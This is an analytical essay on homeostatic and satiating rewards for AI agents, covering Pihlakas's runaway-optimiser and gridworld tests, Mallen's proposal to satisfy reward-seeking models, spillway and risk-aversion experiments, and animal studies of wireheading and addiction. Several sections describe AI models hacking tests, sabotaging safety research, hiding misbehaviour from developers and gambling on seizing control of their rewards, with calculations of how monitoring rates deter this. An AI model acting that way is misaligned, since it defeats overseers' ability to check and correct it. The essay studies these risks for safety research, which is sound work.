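It is hard to tell how often the models failed from what Pihlakas and Kuriakose report. They picked out failures by hand to illustrate different patterns, and chose not to give aggregate scores. The annotated files contain only trials with failures, but the complete logs are public, so anyone could count the failures. Some of the failures they print are mild. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku alternated between an even split and 6 to 4, and finished with 659 and 571.

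Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta defend reading individual logs in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, an earlier account of the same work. Failures begin at different steps, and the neglected goal is sometimes A and sometimes B, so averaging the levels across trials would hide the pattern. That is a good reason not to average the levels, but the failed trials could still be counted. They report that some trials succeeded throughout, and that a model that had started to run away usually did not recover. With 10 trials per model, a count would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. If 6 out of 10 failed, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

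The age of the models is a bigger limitation. The team did most of the research at a hackathon in January and February 2025, and the revision of February 2026 still reports on the same two models. There appears to be no replication on models released in 2025 or 2026. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether current models would fail in this way, particularly models that reason at length before answering. Pihlakas and Kuriakose worry that such models could be more susceptible because they repeat similar steps in their reasoning, but a model could also use that reasoning to check the level before eating.

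Other work makes some kind of long-run drift more credible. Pihlakas and colleagues point to Vending-Bench, in which language models ran a simulated vending machine business. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong, often in loops from which it rarely recovered. As in the balancing tasks, these breakdowns did not seem to depend on the model running out of room for its history. More recently, *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) studied whether long discussions between models settle into stable behaviours that don't depend on the topic. Neither study gave models quantities to hold at a target, so they support drift more than runaway optimisation.

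### Homeostasis in a gridworld

Pihlakas has also built a set of five-by-five grid worlds, described in *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (2025), in which agents have to find food and water and regulate how much they consume. The agents earn reward for eating and drinking, and incur separate penalties for having too little or too much. Some environments add gold and silver, which have no upper limit but can earn diminishing returns. In the sharing environment, two agents need the same square of food but only one can eat at a time, and each earns a cooperation score when it lets the other eat.

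Unlike the text-only tasks, these tests include agents trained on the bounded rewards. Pihlakas trained agents with PPO, A2C and DQN (a neural-network version of Q-learning) for about a million steps per trial, then tested them on new layouts. He ran 100 trials for each algorithm and network design. GPT-4o mini had only one trial per environment, with one episode in which it could learn from its rewards and another in which it acted without seeing them. The table gives average scores, using the best of three network designs for each algorithm.

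| Environment | Random | DQN | PPO | A2C | GPT-4o mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food without a limit | 0.85 | 19.88 | 9.46 | 0.62 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food homeostasis | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.28 | −92.29 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink homeostasis | −181.76 | −182.10 | −184.48 | −184.54 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Food and drink, with gold and silver | −176.47 | −173.47 | −182.58 | −183.18 | −167.60 | 16.82 |
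| Food sharing | −87.45 | −81.79 | −88.87 | −88.99 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

DQN and GPT-4o mini were nearly perfect at collecting food without a limit, but did no better than random behaviour when they had to keep food or drink within a range. Simple handwritten rules scored well, so the tasks were possible.

The scores look more like the result of starvation than of overeating. A2C agents that trained and tested on a single fixed layout scored about −93 in the sharing environment, which has no penalty for eating too much, so hunger and a penalty for movement must account for that score. GPT-4o mini scored almost the same with food alone (−92.75) and exactly double that with food and drink (−185.50), as one would expect from an agent that consumed nothing in either test. If so, these agents failed to learn how to meet their needs, rather than failing to stop once they had met them.

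The form of the reward may have made learning harder. Pihlakas penalises an agent for being outside the range but does not reward it for getting closer, whereas Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues found that agents learned best when the reward was the change in drive. Pihlakas did not compare the two forms of reward. Training and testing on the same layout helped DQN somewhat, raising its best score for food homeostasis to −72.91 and for sharing to −5.50.

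Scores in the sustainability environment can be misleading. The random agent scored 9.04, higher than the handwritten rules (0.64) and every trained agent, because it took so long to find any food that the food had time to spread across the map.

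## Satisfying what a trained model wants

A developer may discover that a finished model seeks high scores for their own sake, although nobody intended it to. Developers usually respond with more training. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a 2026 essay by Alex Mallen of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests giving the model the high scores instead. Developers would grant a model nearly everything it wants that they can easily provide, unless they catch it undermining their control.

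A satiating reward changes what an agent learns during training, whereas Mallen accepts what a trained model already wants and satisfies it almost in full, regardless of the quality of its work. The timing matters a great deal. Metoyer's agents had free relief while they were still learning, and almost none learned the task. Mallen would offer similar relief to a model that already has its skills.

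### Which wants are cheap

A model "wants" something here if it reliably gives up other things to get it, whether or not it feels anything. The main want Mallen proposes satisfying is for a high score on the current task. For example, a model might want developers to compute a training update with a reward of 1, without caring whether anyone ever uses the updated model, so developers could compute the update and then discard it. Mallen concedes that such a specific want is unlikely to arise naturally. A model that wants to influence its successors, or wants reward only as a route to power, would be hard to satisfy.

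There is some evidence that models do seek scores. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that trains a model on invented documents about what different authorities prefer, such as the program that grades its answers and the company's leaders, then measures whose preferences its answers follow. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), compares four stages in the training of OpenAI's o3. The model increasingly favoured the grader on most of 14 coding evaluations. Its relative preference among users, OpenAI's leaders and EU law changed much less.

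This doesn't show why the model favours the grader. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026), a follow-up by members of the same project, suggests that current models probably please graders without an ulterior motive, though the results would also fit a model that pleases them as a means to some other goal. A guaranteed score would satisfy only the first kind. The follow-up also explains that the tendency may be hard to train away because no training reward can favour a model for not trying to get reward.

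Some hacking may come from habit rather than from a want. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* speculates that models have a fairly general tendency to seek the appearance of success, combined with more specific bad habits. If a model has simply learned to edit any failing test, promising it a perfect score gives it no reason to stop.

### Finding the payment

Mallen proposes measuring the want through choices. Developers take a task like those the model will do in use and fix a neutral outcome for misconduct, such as an average reward or no payment. They then offer two options and adjust the payment S until the model is about equally willing to take either:

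- S for certain, with an optional small bonus for good work
- a 99% chance of whatever cheap outcome the model wants most, and otherwise the neutral outcome

If the neutral outcome is worth 0 to the model and the best outcome developers can easily provide is worth 1, then S is worth 0.99. Developers repeat this on varied tasks until they can predict S without running the experiment each time. In ordinary use, they give the model S whenever it appears to cooperate, and they may add the bonus.

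The 99% figure can be lowered to leave more room for the bonus, which gives the model more incentive to work but also more to gain by breaking the rules.

The method works only for wants that developers can satisfy separately on each task. If a model wants its weights stored permanently, for example, developers can't honestly offer this in one trial and withhold it in the next, because they will either keep the weights or not. In such cases, Mallen would instead use hypothetical choices and the model's own account of what it wants, which are weaker evidence.

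### When a satisfied model would still gamble

Suppose the model could try to seize control of its own rewards. Success would give it the best cheap outcome, worth 1, and failure would leave it with 0. If it has a chance p of success, the attempt is worth p. If it believes with probability c that developers will keep their promise, cooperating is worth 0.99c. It should therefore cooperate as long as

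p < 0.99 × c

A model that fully trusts the promise would gamble only if its chance of success were above 99%. That threshold falls to 89.1% at 90% trust and to 49.5% at 50% trust. A model that normally earns 0.30 and gets no such payment would gamble at any chance of success above 30%.

This assumes that developers notice every failed attempt. If they notice only a fraction q, the model sometimes fails and still receives its usual pay. Writing V for the expected value of that pay, the same reasoning gives a threshold of

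p = qV / (1 − (1 − q)V)

The table shows the chance of success above which a single attempt becomes worthwhile.

| Share of failed attempts noticed | Usual pay worth 0.30 | Promised 0.99, half trusted | Promised 0.99, fully trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 49.5% | 99% |
| 10% | 4.1% | 8.9% | 90.8% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 49.7% |

Even poor monitoring is an effective deterrent when the model trusts that it will receive the promised reward. If it only half trusts the promise, most of this advantage disappears once developers miss most failures. Mallen regards satiation as compatible with AI control, which means monitoring and restricting models that may be misaligned. The table suggests that satiation and control depend on each other.

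Satisfying the model this way also reduces its gain from ordinary cheating. For the coding agent that could rewrite its tests, cheating raised the expected reward from 0.30 to 0.99. If the agent instead receives 0.99 whether or not the tests pass, plus 0.01 if they do, its expected reward is 0.993 for honest work and 0.9999 for cheating, a difference of 0.0069. For work that nobody can check, Mallen would consider dropping the 0.01 bonus and relying on the model's other motives.

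### What the payment might achieve

The hope is that those other motives include a genuine wish to help. Most people would steal if they had no other way to eat, and Mallen points out that this makes hunger dangerous to leave unmet but not a bad motive. If a model differs from what its developers intended mainly in wanting high scores, satisfying that want could leave it free to do the work properly.

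Hunger can also make an animal more obedient. A hungry dog works hard for treats, but only while the trainer controls the food and can see what the dog is doing. The dog has less reason to help when it is out of sight or near a spilled bag of food. Mallen compares the second case to alignment research by AI systems, where it may be easier for a model to produce something convincing than something true, and people may be unable to tell the difference.

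Withholding the score can also make matters worse over time. In Ajeya Cotra's scenario *Without Specific Countermeasures*, developers catch a model misbehaving for reward and penalise it, which teaches it to avoid misbehaviour they can detect. After several rounds, the developers see no misbehaviour, though the model's underlying aim has not changed. In Mallen's alternative, the model has little to gain from hiding things and may even reveal what it wants. Outsiders would also find it harder to recruit the model with offers of reward.

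None of this would hold indefinitely. A model vastly more capable than its developers could be almost certain of escaping their control if it tried, and Mallen doubts that it would stay under their control unless its aims were mostly good.

### Less effort and worse motives

The reviewers of the essay disagreed most about how satisfying a model would affect its effort. The desire for a high score may keep a model working after its program has failed the tests ten times, so a satisfied model may stop early. Mallen thinks some loss of usefulness is fairly likely by default and would measure it before wide use. If the loss were large, the model probably wouldn't be pursuing scores single-mindedly enough to seize control for them, since a pure score-seeker would still work for the bonus.

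Developers could train the satisfied model to work harder, but the training might undo the satisfaction. Mallen worries about something like hedonic adaptation, in which people get used to better circumstances and want more. Advantage normalisation is a further concern because it would cancel the constant reward of 0.99, making the pressure to chase the bonus as strong as it would be without that reward.

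Another objection is that a model's other motives may be worse than its wish for score. Suppose the wish for score has 90% of the weight in the model's choices and a long-term ambition for power has 10%. Deliberately poor work on a safety study would advance the ambition by a tenth, worth 0.01 to the model, but lower its score by a fifth. Without the payment, the model would lose 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 from the lower score, so it does the work well. With the payment, only a fifth of the small bonus is at stake, so it would lose 0.0018. The model then gains more by sabotaging the study, unless developers have at least about a 0.9% chance of noticing.

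Mallen accepts that this could sometimes be a decisive reason not to satisfy a model. The reply is that the satisfied part still has a great deal to lose. In this example, what the model receives is worth 0.89 overall, so it would avoid any plan with a substantial risk of discovery, while a purely ambitious model might not. This caution helps more against open rebellion than against quiet sabotage. Before trying to satisfy a model, developers would therefore need evidence that almost all of its unintended wants take little to satisfy, which is harder than finding one that does.

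Mallen would accept more of this risk with early models that can't plausibly take over, particularly if developers need their help with safety research. Mallen also favours preventing unintended wants, and slowing development if necessary.

### Asking the model, and being believed

Mallen tried a version of the procedure on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, after showing it a draft of the essay. The model had to explain the Stamp Act's relevance to the American Revolution, and could choose between a guaranteed $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for a good answer, and a 90% chance of getting whatever inexpensive thing it wanted most.

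In the first of two samples, the model chose the donation but doubted that it had stable preferences. This choice is very weak evidence of what it wants, because Mallen had limited the alternative to $50 and the certain option was at least as good. When Mallen raised the limit to $60 for the second sample, the model answered the question but declined both options, saying it had no such hidden wants. A summary of its reasoning included a denial that it was a reward-seeker, which Mallen takes as a hint that it regarded such wants as unwelcome.

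The trial shows that asking the model can fail, but little else. Mallen offered odds of 90% instead of 99%, did not vary the payment to find the point of indifference, and did not test whether paying the model changed its work. The model had also read the essay, which explained what the choice was supposed to reveal. Repeated choices on ordinary tasks would be better evidence, and they wouldn't depend on the model's ability to identify its own motives.

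A model that states its wants openly may still doubt that it will be paid. Developers routinely invent scenarios to test models, and a model usually can't check whether they paid it last time. It might also expect them to stop paying once they no longer need its trust. Mallen recommends honouring every offer, including those made in experiments, and donated the money offered in this experiment. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* also treats making credible commitments as a fundamental difficulty in paying AI systems to cooperate. It describes a hypothetical foundation that would hold the payment and be responsible for advancing the system's interests.

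Overconfidence causes a similar problem. A model may respond sensibly to a lottery with a stated probability of 99% but still overestimate its own chance of seizing control, so the procedure could make it look more cautious than it is.

### Training in a want that is easy to satisfy

If the wants that arise by accident are scattered or hard to discover, developers could give a model one on purpose. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, from April 2026, proposes giving the model a wish to score well on the current task. The name refers to the channel that safely releases excess water from a dam. The hope is that when flawed training rewards a hack, it strengthens this wish instead of a general habit of deception or a desire for power.

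The design is meant to avoid several of the earlier difficulties. The model would want a high score only on its current task and only under scoring rules that the developers approve, and the maximum score would be 1. It would also learn to believe what the developers say about its score, so they could satisfy it with a sentence in its instructions guaranteeing the maximum.

But the wish for score might displace the good motives it is supposed to leave room for, since seeking score is enough by itself to do well in training. The model might also use its new skills only when seeking score, and work less well once satisfied. Automatic hacks would still be a problem, but Redwood Research expects them to be easier to spot and train away.

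*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* (2026) tested the idea on Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. The researchers first trained it on invented documents about PRISM-4, a fictional assistant with a drive to score well that works like hunger. They then gave it a "warm start" on 200 programming problems, with examples in which an unsatisfied PRISM-4 decides to hack. Next, they used reinforcement learning on problems where one test was wrong, so a correct program failed and only a hack could earn the reward. During this stage, they told the model in its instructions that it was unsatisfied. Finally, they gave it unseen problems and told it that it was satisfied.

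| Method | Hacking on the final test |
|---|---|
| Spillway training with the warm start | About 10% |
| Spillway training without the warm start | About 100% |
| General permission to hack during training | About 50% |
| Instructions for the specific hack during training | About 0% |

The last two rows are forms of inoculation prompting, in which developers ask for the hack during training so that the model doesn't learn to hack against their wishes. Neither method had preparatory training, so comparing them with the spillway method isn't fair. Asking for the specific hack worked best, but it requires developers to know the hack beforehand, in which case they could often filter it out. The warm start had the same limitation, because its examples used the same kind of hack as the later training.

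The 10% figure may not show that a want was satisfied. The model could simply have learned to hack only when its instructions contain the training message. One reader of the post proposed a control with two unrelated messages, one for training and one for testing. If hacking fell just as much, the drop could be explained without satisfaction. Another reader suggested changing only a few words between the two prompts.

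Two details of the experiment favour the simple rule. The unsatisfied model hacked even easy problems with correct tests, where an honest program would have earned full marks, so it did not need to hack to get its score. The preparatory documents also described how PRISM-4 behaves when satisfied, so the model had already read how it was supposed to behave.

The final test used only 10 problems, and the training contained no task on which the model could become more useful, so the experiment can't show whether satisfaction reduces effort. Researchers had also installed the want themselves. Mallen's original proposal is about models that come to seek scores by accident, and the experiment didn't test whether the same promise would reduce hacking in those models.

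A trained model might want things other than score, such as money or computing power. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and Will MacAskill, proposes training models to value each additional unit of these resources less than the last. Such a model would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The proposal is meant as a second line of defence. If the model turned out to be misaligned, it should still prefer a modest, safe payment to a risky rebellion.

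In a later discussion Thornley used this curve for the value of w dollars:

value = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

This curve gives $40 a value of 0.33 and the gamble a value of 0.32. If a model with this curve had a 50% chance of taking over the world, about $70 would be enough to dissuade it. Dissuading a model that valued resources in direct proportion to their amount would take more than half the universe.

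The curve also makes the objection about effort more precise. A model with $500 already has 99.3% of the value it could ever get, so no bonus can add more than 0.7%. Like other agents with bounded goals, it will therefore protect what it has. Thornley accepts that it will reject any plan with a 0.7% or greater chance of losing the $500. If it thinks people might mistake a good safety plan for a faulty one, it may give them a more flattering plan instead.

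*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) found that developers can induce this caution with a written description of the desired character. The method matched or beat training on labelled examples, and descriptions of what the model is like worked better than procedures for it to follow. The training also changed other behaviours relevant to safety, so developers would have to check for side effects. They can afford to train only on small sums, but the caution has to hold when the prize is enormous. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* tests whether it does by training Qwen3-8B to choose cautiously at low stakes and examining its choices at astronomically high ones.

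## What animals show, and where the comparison breaks down

Much of the appeal of homeostatic rewards comes from animals, which eat when hungry and usually stop when full. Experiments partly support this picture, since rats can change what they pursue as soon as their bodily state changes, even if the new state is one they have never experienced. But rats with normal appetites will stimulate their own brains, take growing amounts of cocaine and overeat rich food, so satiation doesn't protect an animal's reward system from every kind of misuse.

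### A lever that rats had learned to avoid

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether a new need could make an animal want something it had only ever disliked. They trained 12 rats with three levers that slid out of the wall. After one lever appeared, a tube squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. The rats did not have to press anything. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

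The researchers then injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone that mimic sodium deficiency. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) explains that laboratory rats almost never experience this state because their food contains plenty of salt. The next day the levers appeared without any liquid, so the rats could not learn that salt now tasted good. They approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pushed it down more than ten times as often as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever did not change significantly, and they still ignored the lever that predicted nothing, so the injections had not simply made them more active.

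When the rats tasted the salty water again, they showed about 40 times as many signs of pleasure as on any earlier day, but the lever did not become any more attractive. After several days with free access to salt, they partly went back to avoiding it.

This is hard to explain if the rats had stored only a single value for each lever. An agent of that kind would need several tastes to correct the value, much as the thirsty agent described earlier kept returning to the berries, whereas the rats needed none. Robinson and Berridge use a formula from the 2009 paper, which in simplified form is

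pull of a cue = learned reward + log κ + γ × value of what follows

The factor κ is 1 in the bodily state where the animal learned about the cue, so its logarithm is zero. If the learned reward is −2 and sodium deficiency raises κ to 50, the logarithm adds 3.9, which brings the total to 1.9 and makes the cue attractive. κ must be specific to salt, because a general increase would have made the other two levers more attractive too. Robinson and Berridge suppose that the lever revives a memory of the salty taste, and that the brain then values this taste according to the body's current need.

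This result bears on the limitation described earlier, that an agent with separate food and water values can't re-weight a value it has never learned. The rats had learned which lever predicted salt while they had no use for salt. They also needed some inborn link between a lack of sodium and the taste of salt, since they had never felt salt relieve that lack. An artificial agent would need to keep a record of outcomes it doesn't currently want and have a built-in rule about which outcome meets which need. The experiment doesn't show that an animal can want something it has never encountered, because the rats had tasted the salt dozens of times.

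This flexibility is useful, but it makes an agent's goals harder to test. An observer who had watched all the training would have concluded that these rats avoid the salt lever, and would have been wrong on the first day their bodies changed. Tests of a homeostatic agent therefore have to vary its internal state as well as its surroundings.

Rats' flexibility also has limits. Robinson and Berridge note that, in earlier experiments, newly salt-deficient rats often failed to repeat actions that had once brought them salt until they had tasted it again while deficient. Their attraction to a cue could change at once, but the value of a learned action tended to lag. A neural network that has learned which action to take in each situation probably has a similar lag, unless its designer gives it something like the rats' immediate change in attraction to cues.

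Beren Millidge and the readers of *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* disagree about what the rats were doing. Millidge thinks a simple algorithm could be enough, because insects regulate their needs without a cortex. One reader thinks the rats probably imagined the salt and how it would feel. Another explanation in the discussion is that the brain has many small learned predictors, each predicting something such as whether the animal will soon taste salt, and that these predictions feed into its reward system. The experiment is consistent with all three explanations, but it is evidence against the idea that an animal learns a separate policy for each bodily state purely by experiencing that state.

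### Dopamine and the need for salt

Dopamine is a chemical messenger in the brain. A common theory holds that its short bursts signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. If rewards depend on an animal's needs, these bursts should also depend on them.

Recordings from rats show that salty water in the mouth raises dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a deep brain region that helps control motivation, but only when the rat lacks sodium. In five sodium-deficient rats that received ten squirts each, the first five squirts produced larger responses than the last five. Lithium chloride also produces a response, apparently because it tastes like table salt, although it doesn't restore sodium. Potassium chloride produces no response.

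Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, built simulated rats that chose every 15 seconds whether to drink one of two salt solutions or nothing. The reward for each choice was the fall in drive that the rat expected from the taste, minus a small penalty for effort. The rat then compared the expected effect on its sodium level with the actual effect and corrected its estimate for that taste.

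The researchers tuned the model to a drinking test in which potassium made up about a tenth of what sodium-deficient rats drank. They then compared the model's prediction errors with the dopamine recordings, without fitting the model to those recordings. The prediction errors and dopamine signals both shrank as the rats' need for sodium fell, and both responded to sodium and lithium but not to potassium. The remaining differences were not statistically significant.

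This test of the idea is fair but not severe. Six settings of the model had to be estimated from a single figure from the drinking test, and Duriez and colleagues rescaled the two signals to the same starting height before comparing them. With about five rats, a comparison can easily miss a real difference. A simpler rule that multiplies a fixed reward by the animal's present need would probably show the same decline.

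The recordings also don't show the penalty for excess that distinguishes a set point from satiation. When the simulated rats had enough sodium, another drink produced a negative prediction error, but in real rats with enough sodium, dopamine stayed at its baseline. Duriez and colleagues suggest that the baseline may be too low for a drop to show. That could be true, but a reward that fades to zero would explain the lack of change at least as well. Rats with enough sodium do avoid very salty water, so the penalty appears in their behaviour but not in this signal.

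The dopamine signal may not cause the appetite. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, dopamine neurons responded to salt according to the animal's need for it. But a drug that blocked dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens left salt appetite unchanged, although it did affect how much water the animals drank. Switching off the whole region reduced the animals' motivation for salt, so the region affects salt appetite, but apparently not through dopamine.

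### Reward without relief

The lithium result shows that an animal's reward can depend on a sign of relief instead of relief itself. Keramati and Gutkin describe a 1969 experiment that separated the two. Thirsty animals first learned to peck a green key for water. That key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water either to the mouth or through a tube into the stomach. Only the animals that got water by mouth took to the yellow key. But both groups needed the same amount of water before they stopped responding.

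In that experiment, the animals learned what to do from the sensation of drinking, but the amount of water in their bodies determined when they stopped. These roles aren't fully separate, since Yoshida and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which mice learned to prefer fluids that rehydrated them better. Still, a sensation can remain rewarding even when it doesn't relieve a need, as in the earlier saccharin example.

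Electrical stimulation of the brain goes further by also skipping the sensation. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a current into certain parts of their brains. In later experiments, some rats that had only a short time each day to eat spent it on stimulation and starved. This is the clearest case of wireheading in animals, and it occurred in rats with all their normal satiating drives.

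Keramati and Gutkin's explanation of overeating also helps to explain this behaviour. They suggest that very tasty food earns a bonus T that doesn't depend on need:

r = D(now) − D(next) + T

The table applies this to the forager, with a set point of 10, a starting level of 4 and meals of 3 units. The last row extends the formula to a current that supplies the bonus without food. All three rows leave out the energy the agent burns between choices.

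| Choice | 1st time | 2nd time | 3rd time | 4th time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meal | 27 | 9 | −9 | −27 |
| Rich meal with a bonus of 12 | 39 | 21 | 3 | −15 |
| Electrical stimulation worth 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

With ordinary food, the agent stops after two meals, at its set point. With rich food, it eats a third and ends up at 13. When drive is the squared distance, as here, Keramati and Gutkin show that the bonus is equivalent to raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the amount of energy in a meal. Here that is 12/6 = 2, so the agent behaves as if its set point were 12. A snack with the same bonus but only 1 unit of energy would raise the apparent set point to 16. As K approaches zero, the apparent set point rises without limit, so an agent that stimulates itself is never sated.

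The bonus also removes the ceiling on total reward, because every rich meal or burst of current adds T to any reward from a fall in drive. Metoyer's reset action was a milder form of wireheading, because the ceiling still applied to it.

Hunger can still interrupt self-stimulation if it grows fast enough. An agent that is d units short earns 6d − 9 from an ordinary meal. If it always picks the option with the larger immediate reward, it will leave a stimulation worth 12 once it is more than 3.5 units short. But if the stimulation is worth 100, it won't eat until it is more than 18 units short. The forager starves at zero, where a meal would earn only 51, so it would die before choosing to eat.

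Simulations by Keramati and Gutkin showed the same pattern for food. Agents that started far below their set point settled at it when they had normal food, but above it when they had rich food or both. When they had both, they preferred the rich food. Real appetites may overshoot the set point without a special bonus. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020) notes that most food stays appealing to an animal near its optimal state.

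### A set point that rises with use

*eLife* initially rejected Keramati and Gutkin's 2014 theory, partly because obesity and drug-taking are "clearly not physiologically homeostatic". They appealed and added the overeating simulations to show how a homeostatic system could produce behaviour that harms the body. The reply is reasonable, but a theory is harder to refute if it can add a bonus whenever an animal overshoots.

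Animals with free access to cocaine tend to take more over time, and explaining this requires a different mechanism. Keramati and Gutkin suggested in 2014 that tolerance could come from a set point that rises with experience. In 2017, Keramati, Ahmed and Gutkin used this kind of changing set point in a model of cocaine addiction. According to Yoshida and colleagues, the model produces escalating intake and relapses that depend on the dose, and connects two older explanations of addiction, the pursuit of pleasure and the relief of discomfort.

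A rising set point causes drug intake to escalate. Suppose the body clears half of the drug every hour and the animal tops it up to the set point. With a set point of 10 units, the animal takes 5 units an hour. If each day of use raises the set point by 10%, the set point reaches about 26 units after ten days and the animal takes 13 units an hour. The animal still stops whenever it reaches the set point, so its satiation works normally while its intake grows.

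Robinson and Berridge argue instead that drugs can directly strengthen the pull of cues, as sodium deficiency did for the salt lever, but without any underlying need. If they are right, a person could crave a drug they no longer enjoy, even if no set point had moved. The 2009 paper describes a related test in which amphetamine, a drug that stimulates dopamine, changes the pull of a cue for sugar.

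The two explanations suggest different precautions for artificial agents. A designer can rule out the first by preventing the agent's own behaviour from moving its set point. This would make the agent less adaptable, and it would not address the second explanation.

### Where the set points come from

An animal inherits its set points from ancestors that survived with them. It also inherits the way its needs interact. Hunger suppresses sexual behaviour, for example, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. The designer of an artificial agent has to choose the targets, the weights and the shape of the drive, usually without any such history.

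Keramati and Gutkin offer an idea that could narrow this gap. They treat the drive in a given state as the negative logarithm of the probability that evolution has left the animal in that state:

drive = −ln(probability of the state)

States typical of the species have a low drive, and unusual ones have a high drive. A designer with good records could define a machine's drive in the same way. If a healthy machine's temperature is normally distributed with a mean of 60 degrees and a standard deviation of 2, the formula gives a drive of (temperature − 60)²/8 plus a constant. The mean determines the set point, and the standard deviation determines how steeply the drive rises away from it.

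This would work for machine temperatures, but no comparable records exist for how much money or influence an agent should have. Even where records exist, the most common values may not be good ones. Evolution selects for reproduction more than for the animal's health, and Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that a parent may sacrifice its own stability for its young. The difference in origin therefore weakens the case for homeostatic rewards, especially for the quantities that matter most to safety.

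A more basic objection is that bodies may have no set points for agents to copy. One reviewer of the 2014 paper called distance from a set point a "convenient fiction". A reader of *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* makes a similar point about body fat. Fat cells release the hormone leptin, and low leptin leads certain neurons to make the animal hungry. This is a feedback loop, but nothing in it appears to store a target level and compare the current level with it.

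Keramati and Gutkin reply that the two descriptions are mathematically interchangeable, because any level at which a system settles can be treated as a set point. Suppose an animal with h units of fat gains 20 − h units a day by eating and burns h. It settles at 10, exactly as if it were doing gradient descent on a drive of (h − 10)². But if food becomes richer and the gain rises to 30 − h, the animal settles at 15. A true set point would have stayed at 10, and the animal would have had a reason to eat less.

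The equivalence therefore holds only while the environment stays the same, and a set point is supposed to be useful precisely when the environment changes. It is an open question whether this affects the case for homeostatic rewards, since a designer can give an agent a true set point even if animals lack one. But if animals do lack one, their self-regulation is weaker evidence that such an agent would work well.

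Reviewers also objected that an animal can't learn from experience that every dangerous state is bad, because a body that reaches 45°C can't return to normal. Keramati and Gutkin answered with the simulation in which agents turned back before straying far. Artificial agents have an advantage here. They don't have to turn back early, because they can die thousands of times in training and start again.

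### The price of tampering

Wild animals have few ways to tamper with their own rewards. They can't implant electrodes, and an animal that found a way to feel full without eating would soon starve. Software may give an agent much easier ways to tamper, such as a writable variable or an unprotected log file, and the agent may suffer no physical harm from using them. In Metoyer's experiments, even a moderate penalty on the reset action restored learning, which suggests that these differences matter a great deal.

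Animals may rarely wirehead because they rarely get the chance, and the rats with electrodes are evidence for that explanation. This weakens the case for homeostatic rewards. Millidge gives satiation more credit, calling homeostatic loops one of the brain's main defences against wireheading because they stop a pleasure from lasting indefinitely, though he considers them only partly successful.

People sometimes work around the loops. Millidge's example is bulimia, in which eating and then vomiting relieves some of the hunger while the body absorbs few calories. In the forager's terms, an agent at its set point earns a reward of 3 from a rich meal and another 9 from getting rid of it, and can repeat this indefinitely.

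Animal bodies suggest one useful precaution, which is to take the reward and the stop signal from different sources. In the water experiment, the sensation that rewarded drinking and the signal that ended it came from different places, so an animal would have to fake both to feel rewarded and satisfied without drinking. One signal can also correct the other, as in the simulations by Duriez and colleagues. When only lithium was available, the simulated rats drank it at first because it tasted like sodium. As their sodium level failed to rise, they lowered their estimate of what the taste was worth, and by the end they chose lithium only about a fifth of the time. The researchers present this as a prediction, and the correction works only if the agent can't also tamper with the measured level.

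### Curiosity, money and status

Hunger has an obvious point of satisfaction, but many human motives don't. Keramati and Gutkin limit their theory to rewards that have a corresponding regulatory system, and call extending it to novelty and social rewards a key challenge.

Yoshida and colleagues are more optimistic. They cite a proposal that people set themselves financial goals that act as set points, and evidence of a brain circuit that regulates social contact much as other circuits regulate eating. They also see curiosity as separate from homeostatic rewards but complementary to them, because an agent that explores finds more ways to meet its needs. Metoyer's results fit this view, since a simple novelty bonus produced better exploration than a need to explore.

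A financial goal limits a person's pursuit of money only if the goal stays the same once they reach it. The desire for status is even harder to satisfy, because status depends on rank. If ten people each need to be among the top three, at least seven will always be unsatisfied, however much they all achieve.

This difference is one of the more damaging to the safety argument. People rarely seize power because they are hungry. They are more likely to do so from motives such as ambition and greed, which have no clear point of satisfaction. The fact that hunger subsides after eating is therefore weak evidence that satiation would restrain an ambitious agent. Millidge draws a more hopeful conclusion in the discussion of his essay. He thinks people meet their basic needs so reliably because they evolved drives for them, and follow moral ideals less reliably because they lack such drives. A designer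 could in principle build drives for whatever matters, but would first have to find a way to measure it.

### Acting before a deficit arises

Bodies often respond to a need before it exists, for instance by releasing insulin before a meal begins. Physiologists call this predictive regulation allostasis, and some theories of it hold that the body moves its set point in advance.

Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which rats received an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after the same cue each day. On the first day their temperature dropped significantly. Over eight days the drop gradually disappeared, because the rats had learned to warm themselves when the cue appeared. On the ninth day they got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal.

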